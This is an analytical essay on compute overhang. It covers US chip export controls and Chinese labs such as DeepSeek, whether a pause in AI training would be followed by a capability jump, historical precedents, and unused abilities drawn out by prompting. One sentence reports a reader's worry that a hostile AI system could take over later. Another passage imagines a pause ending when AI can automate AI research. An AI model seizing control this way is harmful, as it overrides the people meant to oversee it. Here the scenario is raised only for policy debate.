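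The Trump administration halted H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). President Trump made a larger concession on 8 December 2025, announcing that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a performance score below 21,000, which includes the H200 but not Nvidia's newer B200. Exporters could send China at most half as many of a given chip as they had shipped to US customers. They also had to certify that the sales would not delay American orders and have an independent US laboratory test each shipment.

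### What DeepSeek disclosed

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, released its V3 model in December 2024. According to its technical report, training took 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours, or $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The company used 2,048 chips, so the work took a little under two months.

DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on V3 and released it in January 2025. Training R1 took only about 147,000 more chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental price, according to a paper DeepSeek published in *Nature* that September.

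The $5.6 million that many people compared with American companies' budgets covers only the final run, and DeepSeek's report says that it excludes earlier research and experiments. At OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, final runs took between about 10% and 23% of research compute. If DeepSeek was similar, all the research compute for V3, including the final run, would have cost between $24 million and $56 million at the same rental price, excluding salaries.

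Several methods kept the final run cheap.

- V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, an eighteenth of what it would have taken with every parameter in use.
- DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which take half the memory and which the chips can process up to twice as fast.
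- A model must keep notes on every earlier token while it writes. In a standard design of V3's dimensions, these would take 32,768 numbers per token in each layer of the network. DeepSeek compressed them to 576.
- To train R1, DeepSeek had the model write several answers to the same question and scored them against one another. The usual method needs a second large network to judge how well each answer is going.

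The clearest case of a restriction shaping how a laboratory worked is DeepSeek's engineering to cope with the H800's slow links between chips. DeepSeek reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication, and limited each token to parts of the model on at most four machines.

### How far behind Chinese models were

The first prediction is that restricting compute delays capability. American companies built every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capabilities index between 2023 and the end of 2025. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

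The US government's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (NIST, 2026) reached a similar figure, putting the strongest Chinese model tested by that spring about eight months behind, roughly level with GPT-5. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind. The difference came mostly from tests DeepSeek had not reported, including two that are not public. V4 Pro solved 97% of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but on an unpublished test of moving software from one programming language to another, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

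This helps explain why the gap looks tiny on other measures. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at 2.7%. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). When two models both solve nearly every problem in a test, a percentage gap can't show how much better one is.

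Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, is an example. An analyst interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) called it probably the most capable Chinese model and the best model whose weights anyone can download. But K3 scored 32.2% in a joint US and British test of hacking ability, while leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

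A lag measured in months depends on how fast the leader is improving. At the end of 2025, the best Chinese models scored about 145 on Epoch AI's index and the best American model scored 154, a gap of about nine points. Since January 2026, the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by eight points on average, which Epoch AI converts to only four months. This compares downloadable models with closed ones, but if most of the best downloadable models are Chinese, the Chinese lag shrank in months without shrinking much in capability. The leading models were improving faster, so a similar gap in points equaled fewer months.

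Chinese developers trailed by well under a year in what their models could do, but by about three years in the size of their training runs. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, is 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI had used more than that for GPT-4 by August 2022.

DeepSeek thought the chip shortage was holding it back. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the problem was access to chips, not money. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to lower training compute. These statements are better evidence of a delay than the gap itself, because China was also behind before the controls. GLM-130B, a model from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, beat GPT-3 on several English tests in August 2022, 27 months after OpenAI published GPT-3. The gap has since narrowed, and it might have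 narrowed further without the controls, but nobody can observe that.

### Did scarcity produce better algorithms?

The second prediction is that developers who can't buy more chips will work harder on algorithms. This differs slightly from Gwern's claim, which was about whether emulation or written AI would arrive first. Epoch AI's estimates allow a rough comparison of models whose training compute is known or guessed.

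| Model | Country | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | US | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139 |
| Grok 3 | US | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | China | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145 |
| gpt-oss-120b | US | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145 |

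R1 matched Grok 3 with about a ninetieth of the compute. That comparison overstates DeepSeek's efficiency, because R1 reasons at length before it answers and the tested version of Grok 3 did not. But an updated version of V3 from March 2025, which also answers directly, scored 137 with about a hundredth of Grok 3's compute, so the difference in efficiency was still very large.

But xAI was unusually wasteful. OpenAI could buy as many chips as it could afford, and its gpt-oss-120b, released seven months after R1, did about as well with only slightly more compute. Qwen3-235B-Thinking and Kimi K2 Thinking scored five points higher than gpt-oss-120b with about the same compute. The difference may come from better methods or from what their developers learned from American models.

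The formula that Ho and colleagues used to measure algorithmic progress also implies that software improvements from GPT-4 to the March 2025 version of V3 cut the compute needed for the same performance nearly tenfold each year. That is somewhat faster than the sixfold average they found for leading models, but well within its uncertainty.

AI developers benefit from more efficient algorithms even when nobody restricts chips. Google researchers developed the idea of using only part of a network for each token years before the controls, and American laboratories were short of chips too. So the controls probably changed which problems Chinese engineers worked on, but I see little sign that algorithms improved faster because of them.

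The savings reach customers. NIST found V4 Pro cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests. Across all seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies with far more chips could use them. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to make AI safer by limiting hardware. If a shortage leads one group to find better algorithms and everyone else can copy them, every chip already in service becomes more useful.

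### What followed each relaxation

According to the catch-up claim, loosening a restriction should cause a jump in capability. Export controls are an odd test of this because they stop chips from piling up in the restricted country. Chinese laboratories could still accumulate methods, however. If those methods worked well with many more chips, a laboratory that suddenly got the chips should improve quickly.

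The return of the H20 in July 2025 had no such effect. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, released that month, was about four months behind the best American models on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek's V3.2 scored about the same in December, about eight months after American models had reached that level. But few of the chips had arrived. The Chinese government discouraged companies from buying them, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in October.

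The H200 decision had a similarly slow start. On 14 July 2026, seven months after Trump's announcement, the official in charge of export controls told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of the chip to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Moonshot released Kimi K3 two days later. The developers of that summer's strong Chinese models must have trained them on other chips, so the relaxation does not explain those models, even though it preceded them.

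Part of the delay was Beijing's choice. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) dates the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent to August. Each company's US licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) quotes a Georgetown University researcher who says the Chinese government would rather build demand for its own chip industry.

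Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter and announced in November that it had stopped. At $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 H200s, a twentieth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

Even so, this is a lot of compute by Chinese standards. Running at a quarter of their rated speed, 80,000 H200s would take two days to perform as many operations as V3's training run used, and about two months to perform 10^26 FLOP. Their owners would first have to install them and would probably divide them among several companies and uses. Any effect on Chinese models should therefore appear in 2027, so the lack of a jump by early December 2026 is only weak evidence against the catch-up claim.

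### Ways around the controls

Chinese developers had more compute than you would expect from the export rules, so the controls appear to have delayed AI less than a real limit on hardware would.

Some companies had bought chips early. DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s before the controls began. In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because they expected tighter rules.

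Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated that another 10,000 to several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Even 10,000 would be enough for almost five clusters the size of the one that trained V3. The largest known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia.

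Chinese companies could also legally rent time on chips that somebody else owned abroad, in Malaysia for example. Since November 2023, a company headquartered in China has needed a US licence to buy advanced chips, even for a data centre in another country, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) explains. The United States moved to close the rental gap only on 16 November 2026. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving Chinese companies must now identify their users. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need additional licences.

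The rental market may have been much larger than direct sales. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in revenue over the next year, according to Technopolis News. That is about five or six times the annualized third-quarter licensed sales to China, though some of the lost revenue would come from customers with no connection to China. Technopolis News also reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres abroad, but doesn't describe the signs.

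Training on American models' answers also distorts the test. It makes Chinese algorithms look better than they are, because estimates of training compute leave out the compute behind those answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. DeepSeek denied in its *Nature* paper that it had deliberately trained V3 on OpenAI's output, but acknowledged that the web pages in its training data contained a lot of that output.

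Finally, American companies kept advancing. Each of their models showed Chinese developers what was possible, and often gave them published methods or answers to imitate. Following a leader probably takes less compute than being first. If every country restricted chips at once, developers would have no leader to copy and no foreign data centre to rent from, so the same limit on hardware could delay them much longer than the seven or eight months seen in China.

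## Would a pause in AI be followed by a jump?

Export controls restricted the hardware itself. Most proposals for a pause would instead stop developers from training larger models while chipmakers kept improving their chips. According to the catch-up claim, developers would use the better chips as soon as the pause ended, and AI would jump to roughly where it would have been without the pause. People have used this version of the overhang idea in policy debates more than any other, nearly always to argue against pausing.

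No general pause has taken place, so the claim has had no direct test. AI Impacts pointed out in 2023 that it depends on somebody suddenly lifting or evading the restriction, and on developers being able to return quickly to their old path. A ceiling on training that rises a little every year doesn't release a backlog all at once, and a policy that only makes computing power more expensive doesn't create one.

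### The argument before the pause letter

Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022) collected the reasons people had given her for not trying to slow AI down. One was that progress may follow an underlying curve that developers can't change, such as the amount of money available for hardware. If they push ahead now, they stay close to the curve and have less room to speed up later. On this view, powerful AI arrives on the same date either way, but pushing ahead gives people more time beforehand to learn from fairly advanced systems. Another reason was that careful developers can delay only so long before competitors overtake them, so they should save the delay for the end, when safety research would achieve the most. Grace found these arguments plausible but also "plausibly wrong", and knew of no decisive analysis.

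One reader of her draft objected that slowing AI would make it easier for a hostile system to take over later, because computing power and efficient algorithms would have built up by then. Another commenter guessed that banning training runs costing more than $10 million would bring human-level AI slightly sooner, because researchers would turn to better algorithms. There has since been little sign of such an effect from the export controls.

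Grace also quoted a weaker argument that Yudkowsky had made earlier in 2022. He thought that if the leading laboratories held back, others could build something equally dangerous within about two years, because chips were everywhere and algorithms kept improving. On this view, a pause helps only briefly. The catch-up claim is stronger when people use it to argue that a pause would do harm. None of these writers estimated how large the jump would be.

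### The letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, published an open letter two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories, who included Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, asked all laboratories to pause the "training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. Meyer (2023), in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, reported the day after the letter came out that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had said little in response. Developers kept making their training runs larger, and GPT-6 Astra took about 43 times as much compute as GPT-4.

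The researcher Matthew Barnett made the fullest overhang case against the letter, in Twitter threads that readers summarised under a post from the blog Planned Obsolescence. He noted that the proposal would stop large training runs but allow work on algorithms. Companies in 2023 couldn't quickly make their runs a million times larger, but after a long ban they might. A government might then lift the ban overnight, for example to win a war. Supporters who saw this danger would want to extend the ban, and the overhang would keep growing.

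In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett argued that governments would probably extend a temporary pause by default, because nobody could prove that a new system was safe. He also warned that ending the pause could make capabilities jump "almost overnight". The jump would require the pause to end, so both worries can come true only if governments keep renewing the pause for years and then abruptly lift it.

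Kelsey Piper, who wrote the Planned Obsolescence post, described another way a pause could lead to a jump, even without better chips. OpenAI was perhaps the only laboratory that could train anything larger than GPT-4 within six months. Its rivals could use the pause to build models of GPT-4's size, and OpenAI might then try to regain its lead with a bigger run than it originally planned. Piper wanted AI to slow down, but preferred mandatory audits to a single short pause.

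The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* argued that a six-month pause was too short for others to catch up. Google took longer than six months to announce a model trained on more compute than GPT-4, which supports this claim.

Yudkowsky wanted a much stricter policy. In a passage quoted in *bruce's Shortform*, he called for a ceiling on training compute that would fall over the years to offset more efficient algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a ceiling set at GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to about 8.6 × 10^22 after five years, roughly a quarter of what GPT-3 took. By then far more people would own enough chips to break the rule, so inspection would get harder each year. But a ceiling that fell fast enough would stop better algorithms from adding to what developers could do during the ban.

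### How large a backlog could grow

If a pause lasts T years and the compute a dollar buys grows by a factor of g each year, the same budget buys g^T times as much compute at the end of the pause as at the start.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts g at about 1.3, and Epoch AI puts it at about 1.5 since 2023. If g is 1.35, the same money would buy 1.35^5, or about 4.5, times as much compute after a five-year pause. According to Epoch AI, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Cheaper chips alone would therefore make up for a little less than one of the five lost years of growth.

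At these rates, developers get back about 19% of the growth in compute lost to a pause of any length, or about ten weeks for every year paused. After a six-month pause, as proposed in the 2023 letter, the same budget would buy 16% more compute, which makes up for about five weeks of lost growth.

This changes if other things also advance. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithms improve about threefold a year. Combined with fivefold annual growth in training compute, ordinary progress is about 15-fold a year. The total computing power of the AI chips sold has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, including improvements in each chip.

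| What keeps advancing during a five-year pause | Gain at the end | Equivalent in years of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| Total chip output | 98 | 1.7 |
| Compute per dollar and algorithms | 1,090 | 2.6 |
| Total chip output and algorithms | 24,000 | 3.7 |
| Everything, as if there were no pause | 760,000 | 5 |

The rows for chip output assume that developers get the same share of chips as before, but developers could also raise their budgets. If the most they were willing to spend on a run doubled every year, they would want 143 times as much compute after five years and would have to take some of the chips from other users.

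A ban would have to last about 46 years, at a g of 1.35, for cheaper chips to produce Barnett's millionfold increase. If chip output and algorithms both kept growing at the rates in the table, seven years would be enough for an equivalent gain.

A commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* got a much larger figure for a pause of only three years. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card was about four times as good as its predecessor, the 3090, at running models. The commenter assumed three more generations would arrive in three years, each four times as good as the last, so a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much compute. If algorithms improved as quickly, the total gain would be 4,096 times, and if companies also doubled their spending every year, it would be about 32,000 times.

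The hardware part of this estimate is far too high. Nvidia had taken two years to get from the 3090 to the 4090. At the commenter's rate, the compute a dollar buys would have risen more than 30-fold since that exchange in May 2024. At Epoch AI's rate, it has risen less than threefold, even during an enormous boom. The assumption about algorithms is more reasonable. It amounts to a fourfold improvement a year, which is between the threefold and sixfold estimates of Ho and colleagues.

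With 1.5-fold growth for hardware and the commenter's other numbers unchanged, the total falls from 32,000 to about 1,700. That would still make up for about two and a half of the three lost years. So even if the commenter is badly wrong about chips, they could still be right to expect a large jump, provided research and budgets keep growing at nearly full speed during a pause.

All these figures depend on developers being able to use the extra compute well immediately. AI Impacts doubted this, because a team would probably do better on a run of 10^28 FLOP if it had done one of 10^27 a year earlier. AI progress also leads to further progress by bringing in revenue, attracting researchers and producing data about how people use the models. A pause would weaken all three effects.

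Some progress would continue publicly during a pause. According to *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a single improvement in prompting, fine-tuning or the software around a model can help as much in a particular area as five times the training compute, and sometimes more than 20 times. A ban on large training runs would not stop developers from adding these improvements to existing models. People would get used to them during the pause and be less surprised by them afterwards, though many of the improvements would also work on the larger models that followed.

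### Precedents from other technologies

In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, published by AI Impacts in December 2023, Jeffrey Heninger looked for technologies in which a steady trend paused and then a burst of growth returned it to the trend. The pause had to have an outside cause, such as war or regulation, and the burst had to come from a better input, which for AI would be faster chips. He checked 135 entries in a database of production costs and 21 case studies, several hundred graphs in all, and his short answer to the title's question was "No".

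The closest match to a pause followed by a jump was the land speed record. It rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Apart from one new record in 1947, it then hardly moved until 1963. Engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft in the meantime, but private buyers could get them only after airliners began to use them in 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and drivers raised it very quickly for the next two years. They did not quite reach the old trend, and another pause followed. Very little money was at stake, so nobody had hurried to put a jet engine in a car. A more valuable technology might have caught up sooner and more smoothly.

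Optical cable capacity matches the predicted pause and jump more closely, but an overhang doesn't explain it. Capacity stalled because the next design needed three changes at once, and it caught up once engineers had made all three. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts, whenever physicists found a new design.

Heninger considered two cases of regulation. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933 while manufacturing methods improved. He found no usable data on production costs before and after the ban, but people drank less after it than before, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in price. Nuclear power became steadily cheaper in the 1960s, then much more expensive as safety rules tightened. Its supporters hope that looser rules would cut construction costs tenfold, back to their 1960s level. They don't expect the millionfold fall needed to reach where the old trend would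 have put costs today.

Heninger's search is good evidence that a jump is not the normal result of a pause. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if a complete ban on a valuable technology suddenly ended, because that has hardly ever happened. Heninger saw many pauses followed by similar or slower growth, but he doesn't say how many had an outside cause. Among the cases he describes in detail, only the land speed record has a pause with an outside cause, a clear end and usable data, and the record partly caught up afterward.

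He doubted the claim partly because such endings are rare. Governments tend to extend temporary bans or replace them with other rules. In 1974, for example, biologists halted all experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following year, after a conference at Asilomar in California, they replaced the halt with strict guidelines.

Readers of the post argued most forcefully about the US Navy. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 almost stopped the construction of battleships, while aircraft and their engines kept improving. By one set of figures, the Navy's tonnage grew 5.8-fold between 1940 and 1945. A commenter who counted only aircraft carriers, treating each small carrier as 30% of a large one, calculated 8.4-fold growth.

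Heninger looked into this and found something like an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. A writer on naval history then persuaded him that the tonnage data were unreliable, since they mixed warships with support ships and were sometimes wrong by a factor of ten. The treaty limits had also ended in 1936, years before most of the growth. The United States built so many ships because it was at war, and would have built a great many even without the earlier limits. The example does support part of Barnett's argument, that a government at war can expand a restricted technology very quickly once it decides to.

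Another reader of the AI Impacts post objected that progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, while progress in AI may be limited mainly by compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. The land speed record was also limited by something developed elsewhere, an engine that other industries were paying to improve. How well the comparison applies to AI depends on who pays for better chips.

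### Who would pay for better chips during a pause?

Heninger expected a pause in AI to slow the progress of chips, because AI developers are among the main customers for graphics processors and Google makes its TPUs only for AI. By contrast, jet engines could improve while nobody was breaking records, because their makers never depended on racing drivers.

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* extends this to everything else that progress needs. If developers couldn't train larger models, investors would put less money into chip design, factories, research and the software that runs large clusters, and fewer people would enter the field. Some of the missing work has to happen in sequence, so it might take almost as long after the pause as it would have taken without one. A sharp jump would be more likely if a pause held back only one input and the rest advanced as usual.

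Commenters replied that Nvidia also sells graphics cards to gamers, that demand for running existing models would keep rising, and that commitments chipmakers had already made would keep research going for a few years. One commenter thought a pause would have to last at least five years, and look likely to continue, before it discouraged people from entering the field.

The reply about gamers is weak in 2026. Data centres supplied about 93% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter it reported in November, according to Xinhua's "Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth".

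The reply about existing models is much better. A ban on final training runs alone would have freed only about a twentieth of OpenAI's chips, given how the company divided its compute in 2024 and 2025. It would still have used the rest to serve customers and run experiments. Demand for chips would fall sharply only if investors had been buying them mainly in the hope of much better models. Some surely are, but nobody has measured how much of the spending depends on that hope.

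A company under such a ban would also keep the chips that serve its customers, and could switch them to training on the day the ban ended, without waiting for new chips. At a quarter of their rated speed, the chips Anthropic had at the end of 2025 could perform about 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, roughly 2.5 times the training compute of GPT-6 Astra. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 2.6-fold a year. If demand for existing models kept it growing at that rate through a two-year ban, the same share of the stock could do almost seven times as much training in 90 days.

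The size of the backlog after a pause depends heavily on what is paused. A ban on only the largest training runs leaves most of the demand for chips in place and lets a backlog grow. If governments also stopped nearly all AI research, the backlog would be smaller, because algorithms would stop improving and much of the reason to buy chips would disappear. One commenter thought that only the narrower ban was politically realistic, and that it would cause about 90% of the overhang problem.

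Even a large jump doesn't necessarily make a pause harmful on balance. Suppose AI would have taken two years to go from nearly dangerous to dangerous, and that after a five-year pause it takes one. Safety researchers would get five more years with weaker models but one year less with the nearly dangerous ones, which are the most informative. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that this loss would matter much only if developers used up the backlog within months, or a year at most. Whether the loss would then outweigh the gain depends on how much researchers can learn about stronger models from weaker ones, and the two sides disagree about that far more than about chips.

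### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed that call, according to Axios's "AI leaders beg" (December 2026), although their companies had barely responded to the 2023 letter. *We Should Slow Down*, a blog post from August 2026, argues that competing companies can slow down only through government.

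Amodei opposes a general pause. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The compute a dollar buys rises by only 5% to 8% in 60 to 90 days, while the world's stock of AI chips grows by 17% to 27%. A laboratory whose share of those chips held steady could therefore use about a quarter more chips for its new model after a 90-day wait, but it would have had the same chips by that date without waiting.

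A three-month pause would not limit a jump by reducing chip investment, because nobody would cancel a factory over so short a delay. It would avoid a large overhang only because chips and algorithms would have little time to build up. A ten-year pause would give them plenty of time, but it would also give investors good reason to leave, which could limit the overhang.

A laboratory would lose some progress during the wait. Suppose the new model would double the speed of its research. In 90 days without the model, researchers would do what would have taken 45 days with it, so they would fall 45 days behind. The extra chips wouldn't make up for this loss, because the laboratory would have bought them anyway. A laboratory that made such a large step every six months would spend between a third and half of its time waiting, but it would clear each small backlog before the next one began.

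Piper's worry about rivals applies more strongly than Barnett's worry about hardware. If the rule covered only American companies, Chinese developers could use each 90-day wait to catch up. NIST put the best Chinese model it had tested about eight months behind the leaders, so each wait is more than a third of the gap. A laboratory that lost part of its lead might take more risks with its next model.

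Governments could avoid a jump altogether by using the tools in the July letter to relax limits gradually, as AI Impacts recommended in 2023. That would be harder if an international agreement held for several years and then collapsed. Companies would still own the chips they had been using to serve customers, and each government would have a reason to let them train the largest model they could.

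By then the chips might also be more dangerous than they would have been in 2023. In a 2024 discussion of overhangs, one commenter imagined a pause that begins when AI is almost able to do AI research by itself. A small improvement in algorithms could then be enough for the existing machines to automate AI research on a large scale. Another participant thought this required too many things to go wrong together, including a pause long enough for algorithms to improve but too short for safety research to achieve much. A pause beginning at that point has become easier to imagine since METR found that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic, and it would give governments a reason to restrict algorithmic research as well as the size of training runs.

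## Unused abilities and the case for releasing models early

Anyone who fears a jump after a long pause has a reason to want developers to build and release each model as soon as they can, so that every step is small. "Developmental Stages of GPTs", a forum post of July 2020, suggested in passing that scaling up language models early at least makes a hardware overhang less likely. Andy Jones opened *Are we in an AI overhang?* with that remark, then worried that the overhang already existed.

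The case for early release also draws on the unused-ability claim. If models can do much more than anyone has asked them to do, it is better to discover those abilities while the models are weak. Millions of users will also try things that never occur to a developer's own testers.

### Abilities that nobody had tested for

Two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark warned in his newsletter of a "capability overhang" in language models (Clark, 2022, *Import AI 310*). He was discussing a list of 137 abilities that the researcher Jason Wei had found in large language models but not in smaller ones, such as arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions about medicine. People knew about these abilities only because somebody had written a test for each one. Clark concluded that "today's models are far more capable than we think".

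Wei's list alone doesn't prove Clark's claim about what a finished model can already do, because it records what changed when developers built larger models. His inference is still sensible, since researchers probably haven't thought of everything worth testing. But it doesn't show how important the undiscovered abilities are. The list includes Swahili proverbs, for example, and an undiscovered ability to handle those would matter less than an undiscovered ability to hack.

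The claim is also hard to disprove. When a model fails at a task, it may lack the ability, or the user may have prompted it badly. As Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* puts it, "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". The best test is to keep a model fixed, change how people use it, and measure the difference in performance.

### Gains on unchanged models

Researchers were already testing models for unused abilities in 2022. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues gave Google's PaLM a few solved examples before each question in a set of school mathematics problems. PaLM solved 17.9% of the problems when the examples contained only answers and 56.9% when they also showed the reasoning.

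Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that the examples weren't necessary. When they added "Let's think step by step" to each question, an OpenAI model's score on the same problems rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues had PaLM answer each question 40 times and took the most common answer, which raised its score to 74.4%.

Software around the model can help just as much. In 2024 John Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on 2,294 real bug reports. The model fixed 1.3% of the bugs when it was given some relevant files and one attempt to write a correction. It fixed 12.5% when it used SWE-agent, a program that let it search the code, edit files and run tests.

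| Model | What changed | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | Examples that show the reasoning | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| OpenAI's text-davinci-002 | One added sentence | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| PaLM, already shown the reasoning | The most common of 40 answers | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Tools for searching, editing and testing | 1.3% | 12.5% |

A smaller version of PaLM, with 62 billion parameters, took about a ninth of the full model's training compute. With the better examples in its prompt, it solved 29.9% of the mathematics problems, well above the full model's score with ordinary examples. On this test, the better prompt therefore raised the score more than a ninefold increase in training compute did. But a prompt can only draw out abilities that a model gained in training, and the better examples slightly lowered the score of a version with 8 billion parameters.

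Some of the gains also require more inference compute. Answering a question 40 times takes 40 times as much computation as answering it once, so part of the unused ability came from extra compute that nobody had yet thought worth buying.

Developers have since tapped much of this unused ability by training reasoning models to do what users had been requesting in prompts. The prompting results of 2022 were therefore an early sign of the gains that o1 brought two years later, although Clark did not predict reasoning models.

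In March 2023 Clark said the same about GPT-4, predicting that people would spend years discovering what it could do (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, 2023). SWE-agent, which came out a year later, supports him, although it used an updated version of GPT-4. The prompting results came out before his 2022 newsletter, so that statement described a known pattern more than it forecast one. The 2023 statement was a forecast, and its direction was right, but he didn't say how large the gains would be.

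### What ChatGPT added

ChatGPT looks at first like an even better example. In an interview published in January 2023, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had offered developers the model behind ChatGPT for about ten months before the launch. He said he had expected somebody to build a chatbot with it and had encouraged people to try, but that nobody quite did (*Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*).

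Liam Fedus of OpenAI said in MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built from the people who made it* (2023) that ChatGPT started from the same language model as InstructGPT, which OpenAI had released in January 2022. His team used a similar training method but added conversations, which helped a lot. John Schulman, who also worked on ChatGPT, said that the two models got similar scores on standard tests but ChatGPT was easier to use.

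OpenAI had also improved its training method by then. The version of GPT-3.5 that developers had been using learned by imitating good answers. Its successor, text-davinci-003, learned by reinforcement from human ratings, and OpenAI released it only in the week of ChatGPT's launch, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*. So for most of the ten months, developers had the same underlying model with less final training.

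That final training took little compute and made a large difference. OpenAI reported in its InstructGPT paper that teaching a model of GPT-3's size to follow instructions took about 65 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of GPT-3's training compute. People who compared answers preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

ChatGPT doesn't count under the strict version of the unused-ability claim, because OpenAI had retrained the model. But so little training can't have taught it much about the world, so most of what impressed users must already have been in the underlying model. All it needed was that training and a web page where anyone could type.

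OpenAI's own rules had also restricted what developers could build. A commenter on the Altman interview recalled that the company had long forbidden most interesting uses of chatbots. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes how the company reviewed customers' proposed applications, limited their usage of the models, and at first capped the length of generated text. Altman wondered why nobody had built ChatGPT, and these rules might have discouraged developers from trying.

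Use grew fast once the barriers were gone. Some OpenAI employees had bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an article quoted on Willison's blog. ChatGPT had a million users within five days and 100 million within two months. Alan D. Thompson reports in *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT* (2022) that GPT-3 had taken two years to reach its first million.

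These figures mostly measure access. GPT-3 had a waiting list until late 2021, and customers paid to use it, while ChatGPT was free and open to the public. The employees who made the bets knew what the model could do but misjudged how many people would want it, which they could not have learned from any benchmark.

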